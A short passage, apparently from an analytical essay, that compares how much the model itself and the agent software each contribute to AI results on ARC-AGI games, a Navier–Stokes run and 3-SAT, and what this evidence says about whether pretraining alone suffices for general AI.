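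The model still mattered a great deal. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July, probably with the standard software, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with that software in September. Agent software can partly make up for a weaker model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho that reached 100% on the public demonstration games in July by building and testing a program that models each game. The main results used games that are not public, so the scores are not directly comparable.

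Nobody has published a comparison of this kind for the mathematical results. The Navier–Stokes run combined a new model, thousands of agents, tools and human steering, and OpenAI did not report what an older model would have achieved with the same help. A smaller search was enough for 3-SAT, which suggests that the model was the main cause there, but one case cannot show how much the model contributes in general.

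All of this evidence bears on the weak claim, that general AI will be a network trained by gradients. It hardly tests the strong claim, that pretraining alone is enough, because none of these results came from a model that had only been pretrained. Even the 96.7% that GPT-6 Astra scored without reasoning came from a model that had gone through later training and relied on OpenAI's software. In the Navier–Stokes run, the agents passed their discoveries to one another as text, and their weights changed only when OpenAI replaced the model with a version that had trained for longer.
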